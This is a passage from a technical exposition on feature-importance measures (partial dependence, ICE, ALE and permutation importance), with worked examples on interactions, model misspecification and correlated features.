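Greenwell and colleagues start from the observation that features with flat PD curves tend to matter less to the model. For a numerical feature, their score is the standard deviation of the curve's heights at k grid points:

score = √[ Σ (PDⱼ(xₘ) − average height)² / (k − 1) ].

For a categorical feature, the importance score is the difference between the highest and lowest points on the effect curve, divided by four. This is a rough estimate of the standard deviation in small to moderate samples.

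One of their tests used 1,000 simulated rows, with an outcome of 1 + 3·X₁ − 5·X₂ plus slight noise and both features uniform between 0 and 1. In theory, the score of X₂ is 5/3 (about 1.67) times that of X₁, and the estimated ratio was 1.65. They also trained a neural network on ten features, only five of which influenced the outcome. The PD score ranked those five highest. Two older scores, which use the network's connection weights, each ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

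Since the PD score requires only predictions, it works for stacked models, which combine the predictions of several models and have no built-in importance score. Computing the score also produces the PD curves, which show the direction and shape of each effect. The vip package by Greenwell and Boehmke can print a miniature PD curve next to each feature's score.

However, the rule for categories gives scores on a different scale from the rule for numbers. Suppose a yes-or-no feature changes the average prediction by 100. Its score is 25, no matter how common each answer is. The standard deviation over the data would be 50 if half the rows were "yes", but only 17 if 3 percent were. A model's yes-or-no features will therefore rank too low against its numerical ones when the two answers are equally common, and too high when one answer is very rare.

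The score also depends on the choice of grid, because the formula gives every grid point equal weight, even where there are few rows. If the grid contains every distinct value of a feature such as income, a handful of very high incomes can add as much to the score as many ordinary ones. Greenwell and colleagues note that outliers can cause large swings in the curve and suggest more robust measures of spread, such as the median absolute deviation. Using quantiles as grid points also reduces the problem, because quantiles lie close together where the data are dense.

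Zhu and Apley's main-effect score is the variance of the ALE curve over the data, which weights each interval by its number of rows. In the six-row example, the score of X₁ is (25 + 1 + 36)/3 = 20⅔. The variance of the PD curve at the same three upper edges is 10⅔. If a feature has no interactions, its ALE score is the variance of its term in the model, so correlations with other features do not affect it.

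### What an average curve hides

In Model A, where f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, the PD and ALE curves for X₂ and X₃ are flat, so both features score zero despite their high total indices. *Partial Dependence Variance*, a page in the documentation of the Python library Alibi, lists this as a drawback of the PD score.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the outcome is 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ plus noise when X₃ is negative, and 0.2·X₁ + 5·X₂ plus noise otherwise. All three features are uniform between −1 and 1. The two slopes of X₂ cancel on average, so the exact PD score of X₂ is zero, while X₁ scores 0.12. Yet in each row, the effect of X₂ is 25 times as steep as that of X₁. A boosted tree model fitted to 1,000 simulated rows had a nearly flat PD curve for X₂, but the ICE curves for X₂ formed two groups with opposite slopes.

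**Friedman and Popescu's interaction statistic.** Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed a way to measure the missing part in 2008. Their statistic subtracts the PD function of Xⱼ and the joint PD function of all the other features from the model. If Xⱼ has no interactions, nothing is left. With every function centred at zero, the statistic is

Hⱼ² = Σ [f(xᵢ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PD₋ⱼ(xᵢ,₋ⱼ)]² / Σ f(xᵢ)²,

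where the sums run over the rows. In Model A, H² is 0 for X₁. For X₂ and X₃ it is 4/5, the interaction's share of the model's variance. With independent features, the numerator divided by the number of rows estimates the variance of all interactions that involve Xⱼ. Adding it to the variance of the PD curve gives the total index.

The version of the statistic for a pair of features subtracts their two separate PD curves from their joint PD function and divides by the variation in the joint function. Greenwell and colleagues tested it on a boosted tree model of the ten-feature data, in which only X₁ and X₂ truly interact. It ranked the pairs (X₈, X₉) and (X₇, X₁₀) highest, although none of these four features influences the outcome. A likely reason is the small denominator. When a pair hardly affects the predictions, its joint function is almost flat, so even a tiny interaction fitted to noise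 can make up most of its variation.

Greenwell and colleagues propose a different measure for pairs. They hold one feature at a fixed value, compute the flatness score of the other from the joint PD function, and repeat this for many fixed values. If the score varies a lot, the features probably interact. This measure identified X₁ and X₂ in their test, but Alibi gives a case where it fails. Suppose the model predicts 1 when two features between −1 and 1 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The curve for one feature is then a single step between 0 and 1 at every fixed value of the other. The step changes direction but not size, so the score stays the same and the measure is zero, even though the model consists entirely of an interaction. Friedman and Popescu's statistic has its maximum value of 1 for this pair.

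**Scores from ICE curves.** A simpler fix, used by Greenwell and Boehmke, is to compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then average these values over the rows, so that opposite slopes no longer cancel. In Model A, X₂ and X₃ each score about 1.6 and X₁ scores 1. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the exact score is 2.9 for X₂ and 0.12 for X₁. If a feature has no interactions, its ICE curves are parallel and the score equals the PD score. Greenwell and Boehmke therefore think it is probably safest to always use ICE curves for this kind of score.

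When the features are independent, averaging the variances of the curves instead of their standard deviations gives exactly the total index, because each curve varies one feature while the others stay fixed. In Model A these averages are 1, 4 and 4.

**Regional effect curves.** An ICE score shows that a feature matters but not under what conditions its effect changes direction. Regional effect curves help identify those conditions by averaging the ICE curves separately within a few groups of the data. Splitting Goldstein and colleagues' simulated data at X₃ = 0 separates the two slopes of X₂ completely. An algorithm can search for such a split by trying each feature and cut point, then keeping the split that makes the curves within each group most nearly parallel.

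Interactions that change gradually are harder to capture with a few groups. In Model A, the slope of the prediction in X₂ is 2·X₃, which differs in every row. A split at X₃ = 0 gives two regional curves with slopes of about 1.6 and −1.6. The average variance of these curves is 2.55, or 64 percent of the total index of 4. Four groups of equal size increase it to 3.44. More groups capture more of the interaction, but the analyst then has more curves to read and fewer rows to estimate each one from.

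**Second-order ALE scores.** ALE also has curves for pairs of features. The analyst divides the plane of two features into cells, measures how the effect of one feature changes across each cell as the other increases, accumulates these changes, and removes the main effects. Zhu and Apley's second-order score for a feature is the variance of its main effect plus all its pair effects. In Model A, this score is 4 for X₂. The score omits interactions among three or more features, so Zhu and Apley suggest checking what fraction of the model's variance the main and pair effects together explain. If the fraction is well below 1, the score is incomplete.

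### Path-based ALE scores

Zhu and Apley also propose a score that includes interactions of every order without computing them one by one. An ordinary ALE curve averages the differences within each interval before adding them up. Their method keeps the differences separate and joins them end to end into many curves, each using one difference from every interval. The score is the variance of the curves' heights, taken over both the curves and the feature's values in the data.

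In the six-row example, each interval has two differences, which is enough for two curves. One joins the smaller difference in each interval (0, 2 and 6) and the other joins the larger (2, 6 and 8).

| Edge of the X₁ intervals | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of smaller differences | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Curve of larger differences | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

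The ALE curve is the average of the two curves. Both curves start at zero here, but this choice is arbitrary and affects how far apart they are later. Zhu and Apley therefore shift the curves so that they all cross at a common point c, and choose c to minimize the variance. Here c is 4. The shifted heights at the three upper edges are −2, 0 and 6 for one curve and −6, 0 and 8 for the other. The total score is the variance of these six numbers, 22⅓. It is only slightly higher than the main-effect score of 20⅔ because X₁ has a strong average effect in these data as well as an interaction.

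Joining differences by size in this way produces quantile paths. For a smooth model, the curve for a fraction u between 0 and 1 is

gᵤ(x) = ∫ qᵤ(z) dz,

where the integral runs from c to x, and qᵤ(z) is the slope that a fraction u of the rows near z do not exceed. The total score is the variance of gᵤ(Xⱼ) when u is drawn at random between 0 and 1.

In Model A, this prevents opposite slopes from cancelling. The slope in X₂ is 2·X₃, and its distribution is the same at every value of X₂. Each quantile path is therefore a straight line, and the best crossing point is zero. The heights of the lines are distributed like 2·X₂·X₃, so their variance is 4, which equals the total index. X₁ scores 1. The main-effect ALE scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 1, 0 and 0.

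**Why the total score is never below the main effect.** Zhu and Apley prove that the total score is at least as large as the main-effect score, and that the two are equal only if the feature's effect is additive. The proof divides the variance into two parts:

total score = variance of the average curve + average variance between the curves at the same x.

The average of all quantiles of a distribution is its mean, so the average curve is the ALE curve up to a constant. The first part is therefore the main-effect score. The second part cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the curves coincide, which requires the feature to have the same local effect at all values of the other features. In the six-row example, the two parts are 20⅔ and 1⅔.

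A second theorem extends the result to other ways of joining the differences. It requires that, at each value of Xⱼ, the other features' values along the paths follow their distribution among rows with that value of Xⱼ. An analyst can meet this condition by using each row's difference once, in any order. The theorem therefore establishes which score is larger but not by how much. For example, joining rows 1, 4 and 5 in one curve and rows 2, 3 and 6 in the other would give a total score of 21⅓ instead of 22⅓. Zhu and Apley acknowledge that the gap between the total and main-effect scores is an imperfect measure of interaction strength because it depends on the paths.

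Quantile paths can overstate the importance of features in models with jagged predictions, such as random forests and boosted trees. Zhu and Apley illustrate this with 30 rows and the model X₁ + X₂ plus random noise in the predictions. Without the noise, all the differences within an interval would be equal and the paths would coincide. The noise makes the differences vary by chance, and sorting them by size puts the smallest difference from every interval into one path and the largest into another. The paths then spread far apart, as if X₁ had a strong interaction.

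The inflation gets worse with more intervals. Along the lowest path, the noise pushes the curve down in every interval, so the total error grows roughly in proportion to K. If the order of joining were independent of the noise, positive and negative errors would partly cancel, and the total would grow only with the square root of K.

Zhu and Apley's second type of path achieves this by joining rows that have similar values on the other features. With only two features this is easy, since one can sort the rows in each interval by the other feature. For more features they use a procedure similar to growing a decision tree:

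1. Choose one of the other features and split the rows in every interval at that feature's median within the interval.
2. Put the lower halves from all intervals in one group and the upper halves in another.
3. Split each group again in the same way, choosing a new feature each time if necessary.
4. Stop when each group has one row per interval. The differences for these rows form one path.

At each split, the procedure chooses the feature for which the average differences in the two halves are furthest apart. This favours features that interact with Xⱼ, so rows on the same path have similar values of the features that influence Xⱼ's effect. The connected paths still spread apart when there is a real interaction, but they average out much of the noise. Neural networks usually have smoother predictions, and Zhu and Apley found no substantial inflation for them even with quantile paths.

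### Two scores that use the ALE grid without accumulating

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, compute scores from the same differences as ALE but do not add them up into curves. Their total-ALE index is half the average squared difference:

τⱼ = ½ Σ P(Xⱼ in interval k) · E[(f(zₖ, X₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, X₋ⱼ))² | Xⱼ in interval k],

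where zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of interval k. The formula follows an estimator of the total index that Jansen published in 1999, which takes half the average squared change in the prediction after a fresh draw of the feature. The difference is that the total-ALE index moves the feature only from one edge of an interval to the other. Squaring stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, so a feature such as X₂ in Model A gets a score above zero.

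Its main weakness is that it depends on interval width. In the six-row example, the squared differences are 0, 4, 4, 36, 36 and 64, so the index is 12. With six intervals of width 1 instead of three of width 2, every difference is half as large and the index falls to 3. For any smooth effect, the index approaches zero as the grid becomes finer.

Their derivative-based index corrects for this by dividing each difference by the width of its interval:

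κⱼ = (1/K) Σ E[((f(zₖ, X₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, X₋ⱼ)) / (zₖ − zₖ₋₁))²] · σⱼ²/σᵧ².

This is an average squared slope, multiplied by the feature's variance σⱼ² and divided by the outcome's variance σᵧ² to remove the units. In the example, the average squared slope is 6 with either grid.

Borgonovo and colleagues tested both indices on a linear function of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. The total-ALE index was far from the true total indices and ranked the features differently. They attribute this to remaining extrapolation, but the definition alone would produce a mismatch even if the model fit perfectly. For a linear effect, the index is half the squared coefficient times the average squared width of the intervals, which is not the total index. The derivative-based index gave the two correlated features the same importance as three uncorrelated ones with the same coefficient.

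Dividing by the width makes the score stable only if the model is smooth. A decision tree's predictions change in jumps, and a jump of a given height looks steeper as the interval around it gets narrower. If the intervals are equally wide and a feature's values are spread evenly over its range, doubling the number of intervals roughly doubles the feature's derivative-based index when its effect is a single jump, but leaves the index unchanged when its effect is a straight line. In a model with both kinds of effect, the choice of grid can therefore change which feature ranks higher.

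## When permutation importance and effect curves agree

Effect curves ignore the outcome and permutation importance does not, but both start from the same predictions. Scholbeck and colleagues divide the methods that need only a model's predictions into four stages:

1. Sampling: choose the rows to work with, often a subset to save computing time.
2. Intervention: change feature values in those rows.
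3. Prediction: run the fitted model on the changed rows.
4. Aggregation: combine the predictions into a curve or a score.

| Method | Intervention | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curves | Set the feature to each grid value in every row | None |
| PD curve | The same | Average the predictions at each value |
| PD score | The same | Take the standard deviation of the PD curve |
| ALE curve | Move the feature to both edges of its interval | Average the differences and add them up |
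| Permutation importance | Give each row another row's value | Average the loss and subtract the original loss |

The PD score is called variance-based because it adds a variance calculation to the steps for computing an effect curve. Permutation importance is called performance-based because it compares predictions with outcomes.

In the five-row example with the model f = 2·X₁ + X₂, the average permutation importance of X₁ is exactly twice the variance of its PD curve. Giving each row each of the five values of X₁ produces 25 predictions. Their averages at the five values are 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, which form the PD curve and have a variance of 8. Comparing the same 25 predictions with the outcomes gives an average permutation importance of 16. The four stages do not explain why the scores are related this way, or when to expect it, because they describe how to compute a score and not what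 it estimates.

### From permutation importance to ICE and PD curves

The explanation needs three assumptions. The loss is squared error, the features are independent, and the model equals the conditional mean of the outcome, f(X) = E[Y | X], which is the best possible prediction under squared error. The outcome is then Y = f(X) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero at every combination of feature values. Let X′ be the row X with a fresh, independent draw in place of Xⱼ. The prediction error on the altered row is

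Y − f(X′) = ε + [f(X) − f(X′)].

Squaring this gives three terms. The average of ε² is the original loss. The product 2ε·[f(X) − f(X′)] averages zero, because the noise averages zero at every X and is unrelated to the new draw. Only the last term remains after subtracting the original loss:

permutation importance = E[(f(X) − f(X′))²].

The right-hand side equals 2·Tⱼ by Sobol′'s formula for the total index, so the total index Tⱼ is half the permutation importance. Borgonovo and colleagues state this result for a model that predicts perfectly, but the derivation also holds when the outcome is noisy.

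Tⱼ is also the average variance of the ICE curves, while the variance of the PD curve is the first-order index Sⱼ.

To compare the two indices, shift every curve so that its own average height is zero. At any value x, the mean square of the ICE heights equals the square of their mean plus their variance around it. Their mean is the height of the PD curve. Averaging over x gives

Tⱼ = Sⱼ + Gⱼ,

where Gⱼ is the average squared distance between the centred ICE curves and the centred PD curve.

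*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) proves that this distance depends only on interactions. Centring removes the main effects of the other features, since these only raise or lower a whole curve. The main effect of Xⱼ is the same in every centred curve, so subtracting the PD curve cancels it and leaves only the interactions of Xⱼ.

Herbinger and colleagues build regional effect curves by choosing the split that reduces this distance most. In one of their simulated examples, the slope of the outcome in X₂ is −8, plus 8 if X₁ is positive, plus 16 if the yes-or-no feature X₃ is zero. The four possible slopes, −8, 0, 8 and 16, are equally common, and X₂ is uniform between −1 and 1. The exact PD curve for X₂ has a variance of 5.3, while the ICE curves have an average variance of 32, a gap of 26.7. Splitting the rows by X₃ reduces the gap to 5.3, whereas splitting them at X₁ = 0 reduces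 it only to 21.3. X₃ therefore accounts for 80 percent of the interaction. The permutation importance of X₂ for the true function is 64, but neither the size of the interaction nor its source can be determined from that number alone.

### Why the rankings can reverse

In Model A, where f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, suppose that the outcome is f plus noise. The scores are then as follows:

| Feature | PD variance | Gap | Average ICE variance | Permutation importance |
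|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X₂ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| X₃ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

X₁ ranks first by PD and last by permutation importance. An analyst who chose features by their PD scores would keep X₁ and discard the other two, which would raise the expected squared error by 4. Discarding X₁ instead would raise it by 1.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reversal in a function from Goldstein and colleagues, in which the slope of X₂ is −5 or 5 depending on the sign of X₃. X₁ had the highest partial dependence score, but its total index was 0.003 of the output variance, compared with 0.997 for X₂ and 0.998 for X₃.

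Their results also include a third ranking. The average standard deviation of the ICE curves, the score that Greenwell and Boehmke recommend, was 2.91 for X₂ but only 2.51 for X₃, although the two features have equal total indices. The ICE curves for X₂ are all equally steep, so they all have nearly the same standard deviation. An ICE curve for X₃ is a step whose height depends on X₂, so it is large in some rows and almost flat in others. Averaging variances gives the rows with large steps more weight than averaging standard deviations does. The exact relationship is

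Tⱼ = (average ICE standard deviation)² + variance of the ICE standard deviations.

The second term is zero for X₂ and about 2.1 for X₃, which accounts for the difference. An analyst who wants an ICE score that matches permutation importance should therefore average the variances. Palar and colleagues prefer standard deviations for interpretation because they have the same units as the output.

Palar and colleagues also use the spread of the ICE standard deviations as a sign of interaction, but they point out that it can miss one. For X₂, whose effect is entirely an interaction, the spread is zero because the ICE curves differ in direction but not in size. The gap Gⱼ for X₂ is 8.3, the same as its total index.

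As in Sobol′'s product of eight factors, interactions can also leave the ranking unchanged. Palar and colleagues tested a standard function of five independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

10·sin(π·X₁·X₂) + 20·(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10·X₄ − 5·X₅.

X₄ has no interactions and accounts for 0.348 of the variance by both the first-order and the total index. X₁ and X₂ interact, and each has a first-order index of just under 0.20 and a total index of about 0.27. The interaction moves them further above X₃ and X₅, whose indices are about 0.09, but they remain below X₄. PD and permutation importance would therefore both rank X₄ first, X₁ and X₂ next, and X₃ and X₅ last.

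### Agreement in additive models

If the model has no interactions, the gap is zero and permutation importance is exactly twice the variance of the PD curve. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved this for any additive model that equals the conditional mean. If f is a sum of separate functions fⱼ, replacing Xⱼ changes only fⱼ(Xⱼ), so

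permutation importance = 2·Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ)).

This argument requires additivity but not independent features. Gregorutti and colleagues thought it would be difficult to find such a simple expression without additivity, but the total index provides one when the features are independent.

Hooker and Mentch tested the additive case on a linear model with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. With independent features, linear regression, random forests and neural networks all ranked the features in the order of their true coefficients. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the estimated scores also matched the exact ones. The exact permutation importance is 0.375 for a feature with a coefficient of 1.5 and 0.042 for one with a coefficient of 0.5.

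Bar charts of the two scores can look different even when the rankings agree. The first of these features has nine times the permutation importance of the second, but only three times the PD score, because the PD score is a standard deviation. An analyst can put both scores on the same scale by taking the square root of half the permutation importance.

### When the model is wrong

Interactions are not the only source of disagreement. Suppose that Y = X₁ + noise, but that the fitted model is

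f = X₁ + 0.5·X₂,

with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1. The PD curve for X₂ has a slope of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. On fresh data, however, the permutation importance of X₂ is zero. The model's squared error is the noise variance plus 0.25, because the term 0.5·X₂ is unrelated to the outcome. After shuffling, the term is still unrelated to the outcome and still has a variance of 0.25, so the error stays the same.

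The size of the disagreement has a simple formula for linear models. Let β be the true slope of a feature and b its fitted slope. The features are independent, so the other features contribute the same amount to the squared error before and after the shuffle. The contribution of Xⱼ changes as follows:

- Before the shuffle, the error contains (β − b)·Xⱼ, with variance (β − b)²·Var(Xⱼ).
- After the shuffle, it contains β·Xⱼ − b·Xⱼ′, with variance (β² + b²)·Var(Xⱼ), because the two values are independent.

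Subtracting gives

permutation importance = 2·b·β·Var(Xⱼ).

Fisher and colleagues prove a more general formula that also covers correlated features. The PD variance, by contrast, is b²·Var(Xⱼ), which does not involve the true slope. For features with variance 1, the two scores compare like this:

| True slope β | Fitted slope b | PD variance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
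| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.4 |

A fitted slope with the wrong sign makes permutation importance negative, which corresponds to a model reliance below 1. In the last row, the model underestimates a feature's strong effect. Although there are no interactions, this feature ranks below the one in the first row by PD variance but above it by permutation importance. Regression methods that shrink slopes towards zero can produce this pattern if they shrink some slopes more than others. Shrinking all slopes by the same factor changes neither ranking.

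The formula assumes fresh data. On the training data of a least-squares fit, Hooker and Mentch's formula applies instead, and the average score is twice the variance of the PD curve, whatever the true slope is. Their proof relies on least-squares prediction errors being exactly uncorrelated with every feature in the training data. The average score is therefore the same as if the fitted model were the conditional mean, even when the model has fitted noise. If least squares had produced the model X₁ + 0.5·X₂, the training score of X₂ would be about 0.5, compared with zero on fresh data.

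The argument extends to models of any shape. With independent features, an altered row has the same distribution as an intact one, so shuffling does not change the average squared prediction. It changes only how well the predictions match the outcome. Writing m(X) for the true conditional mean gives

permutation importance = 2·E[Cov(f(X), m(X) | all features but Xⱼ)].

In terms of curves, this is twice the covariance between a row's ICE curve and the corresponding curve of the true function, averaged over the rows. If the model is correct, the covariance becomes a variance and the result is again 2·Tⱼ. An interaction that is present only in the model or only in the true function adds nothing to the score.

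A simulation in Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, fits this formula. The outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₁·X₂ plus noise, with independent standard normal features. For the true function, the permutation scores are 4, 4 and 2, although all three PD curves have a variance of 1. The simulation compared four models over 500 test sets. X₁ and X₂ typically scored the same as X₃ in a linear model without an interaction term, and about twice as high as X₃ in models that could represent the interaction.

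### Importance by feature value and by row

Permutation importance is an average over many replacements, and like a PD curve it can hide differences between rows. Casalicchio and colleagues therefore keep the individual terms. For row i, they replace the feature with a value x and record the change in that row's loss:

ΔLᵢ(x) = loss with the feature set to x − original loss.

Plotting this change against x gives an individual conditional importance (ICI) curve, the counterpart of an ICE curve. The average of the ICI curves is the partial importance (PI) curve, the counterpart of the PD curve. The table gives all the values for X₁ in the five-row example, where row 1 has X₁ = 1, row 2 has X₁ = 2, and so on.

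| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 48 | 16 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 48 | 16 |
| Row 3 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 5 | 80 | 48 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| PI curve | 24 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 16 |

The PI curve averages 16, which is the permutation importance of X₁. The row averages also have a mean of 16, so the importance can be divided among the rows. Row 5 contributes 40 percent of it.

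The PI curve here is U-shaped, although the effect of X₁ is linear and there is no interaction. In *Partial and Individual Permutation Feature Importance*, Wagner found the same shape for a random forest trained on an additive function of normally distributed features. Very high and very low values of x are, on average, further from the values they replace, so they cause larger errors. Wagner advises treating the U-shape as a baseline and interpreting only departures from it.

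For an additive model that equals the conditional mean, the baseline follows directly from the PD curve:

PIⱼ(x) = Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ)) + (centred height of the PD curve at x)².

In the example, the PI curve is 8 + 4·(x − 3)². With interactions and independent features, the total index replaces the variance, and the mean square of the centred ICE heights at x replaces the squared PD height. In Model A, the PI curve is 1 + x² for X₁ and 4 + 4x² for X₂. Both curves are U-shaped, and the second is higher, which indicates that X₂ matters more. However, a reader cannot tell from the height or shape of the curve that the effect of X₂ is an interaction.

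Plotting separate PI curves for different groups of rows can show differences in importance that are lost in the overall score. In another simulation by Casalicchio and colleagues, X₁ has a slope of 11 when X₃ = 0 and a slope of 1 when X₃ = 1, while the slopes of X₂ are the other way round. A random forest gave X₁ and X₂ almost equal permutation scores of about 77. But among rows with X₃ = 0, X₁ scored 152 and X₂ scored 1.4, and among the other rows, the scores were 1.3 and 151. The group scores need no new predictions, because they are averages of row scores that the analyst already has.

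The horizontal axis of a PI plot is easy to misread because it shows the value a row receives, not its original value. Casalicchio and colleagues trained a random forest on the Boston house price data and tested it on 166 areas. The percentage of lower-status residents had the highest permutation importance, 32.0, followed by the number of rooms, 15.6. The PI curve for the percentage was highest below 10 because giving an area a falsely low percentage causes large errors. Differences among low percentages matter much less. When the researchers recomputed the scores using only areas with a low percentage, the percentage scored 10.4 and the number of rooms scored 29.6.

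A row's score can also be negative. In 18 of the 166 areas, the model predicted the price better, on average, with other areas' percentages than with the true one. Removing these areas raised the feature's score from 32.0 to 35.3. But noise in the outcome can make a row's score negative even if the model is correct, so removing such rows after seeing their outcomes biases the score upwards. It is more useful to check them for data errors or missing features.

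### Permutation importance and treatment effects

The split into an average effect and an interaction also has a counterpart in medical research. Suppose T is 1 for patients who receive a treatment and 0 for the others, and C stands for their other features, such as age. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it. Researchers observe only one of them. The average treatment effect is E[Y₁ − Y₀]. The conditional effect, CATE(c), is the same average among patients with C = c.

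Fisher and colleagues connect these quantities to model reliance under two conditions. Among patients with the same C, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes, and every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. For the true conditional mean of the outcome, the reliance on T is then

MR = 1 + (Var(T) / σ²) · Σ { E[Y₁ − Y₀ | T = t]² + Var(CATE(C) | T = t) },

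where the sum runs over t = 0 and t = 1, and σ² is the average variance in the outcome that T and C leave unexplained.

In a randomised trial, treated and untreated patients have the same distribution of C, so the two terms of the sum are equal. The permutation importance, as a difference in loss, is then

2·Var(T)·[(average effect)² + Var(CATE(C))].

This is the earlier result for a yes-or-no feature. The variance of the PD curve is Var(T) times the squared average effect, and the gap is Var(T) times the variance of the conditional effects.

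Suppose a trial has equal numbers of younger and older patients, and half of each group receive a drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 points in younger patients and raises it by 10 points in older ones. The average effect is zero, so the PD curve is flat. The conditional effects have a variance of 100, so the permutation importance is 2·0.25·100 = 50. A drug that lowered everyone's blood pressure by 10 points would also have an importance of 50, but its PD variance would be 25. Permutation importance therefore cannot distinguish a drug that helps everyone from one that harms half of its users, but ICE curves can.

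The factor Var(T) also makes the score depend on how common the treatment is. If only 1 percent of patients received the drug that works for everyone, its score would fall from 50 to about 2, and if every patient received it, the score would be zero. An effective treatment can therefore have a low score because it is rare or nearly universal.

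## Correlated features and predictions outside the data

A model can be accurate on every kind of row that occurs in practice and badly wrong on others. When features are correlated, shuffling one of them creates many rows with combinations of values for which the model had little or no training data, and its predictions on those rows can change the importance scores. This rarely happens when features are independent, because the shuffled rows resemble real ones.

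### Implausible rows

Shuffling a column keeps its values but breaks their link with the other columns. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a medical model includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues give the further examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

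Shuffling can also produce rows that are possible but implausible. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, the difference X₁ − X₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Shuffling either column raises it to 1.41. About a third of the shuffled rows then have a difference more than three original standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.3 percent of the original rows.

PD curves have the same flaw, which ALE curves largely avoid. A PD curve computed at every observed value of X₁ uses the same hybrid rows as the all-pairs version of permutation importance, so bad predictions at those rows affect both.

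An analyst can at least mark the doubtful parts of ICE curves. Hooker and Mentch draw each curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the rest of the row. Finding this range requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. Averaging only the solid parts would not fix the PD curve, because the averages at different values of X₁ would then use different sets of X₂ values, and the curve would attribute some of the effect of X₂ to X₁.

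### How trees and neural networks extrapolate

Extrapolation means predicting at feature combinations unlike those in the training data, and different kinds of model do it differently. Suppose that the outcome is X₁ plus slight noise, that X₂ has no effect, and that the training rows lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A split on X₂ then separates high outcomes from low ones almost as well as a split on X₁. A tree that splits first on X₂ and then on X₁ might have these four leaves:

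| X₂ | X₁ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Below 0.5 | 0.25 or above | 0.375 |
| 0.5 or above | Below 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 or above | 0.75 or above | 0.875 |

For a row at (0.9, 0.9), the tree predicts 0.875, close to the expected outcome of 0.9. If shuffling changes X₂ to 0.1, the row falls in the second leaf and the prediction drops to 0.375, although the expected outcome is still 0.9. The training rows in that leaf all had X₁ between about 0.25 and 0.5, but the leaf has no upper limit on X₁. The tree is accurate on real rows, yet shuffling the irrelevant X₂ greatly increases its error.

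Hooker and Mentch found this pattern in 100 random forests, each trained on 200 rows with two uniform features that had a correlation of 0.9. Only X₁ affected the outcome. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on X₁ among the training rows, but they depended on both features in the two empty corners because each tree predicted an average of outcomes from one end of the diagonal or the other.

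Predictions from 100 neural networks trained on the same kind of data varied much more in the empty corners than near the diagonal. Hooker and Mentch compare this to high-degree polynomials, which can swing widely outside the range of their data. A network's extrapolation errors therefore change from one fit to the next, while a forest's tend to go in the same direction every time. A linear model extends its straight line into the corners, which is correct if the true relationship is linear.

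### Model B: correct scores from a correct model

Model B separates the definition of a score from the errors of a fitted model. It is the function

f = X₁ + 0·X₂ + 0.5·X₃,

where all three features are standard normal, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and X₃ is independent of both. Zhu and Apley compare scores on linear models of this form. Because such models are additive, the PD variance, the ALE variance and half the permutation importance are all 1 for X₁, 0 for X₂ and 0.25 for X₃, whatever the correlation. Shuffling X₁ does create implausible rows, but the exact function is right at those rows too.

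Now suppose that the outcome is f plus noise, and that an analyst has fitted the slightly wrong model

g = X₁ + 0.5·X₃ + 0.5·[(X₁ − X₂)² − 0.2].

The extra term averages zero and is small wherever X₁ and X₂ are close together. On rows like the training data, g explains 98.4 percent of the variance of f, so a test on held-out data would hardly reveal the mistake. The scores of g are nevertheless very different:

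| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value for Model B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half the permutation importance of g | 2.40 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| PD variance of g | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ALE variance of g, main effect | 1.005 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| ALE variance of g, quantile paths | 1.195 | 0.195 | 0.25 |

Permutation importance and PD both rank the irrelevant X₂ above X₃. Shuffling X₂ roughly triples the typical size of X₁ − X₂, and squaring this difference turns a negligible term into a large one. Both ALE scores rank the two features correctly, although the quantile-path score of X₂ is not far below that of X₃ because it includes the interaction that the extra term adds.

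### Ten features with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch used a simulation with ten features to show the extent to which real fitting methods make such mistakes. The true coefficients are 1 for X₁ to X₅ and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for X₆ to X₁₀. In the second version of the simulation, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and the other features are independent. Each dataset has 2,000 rows and very little noise. They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and averaged each feature's rank over repeated simulations.

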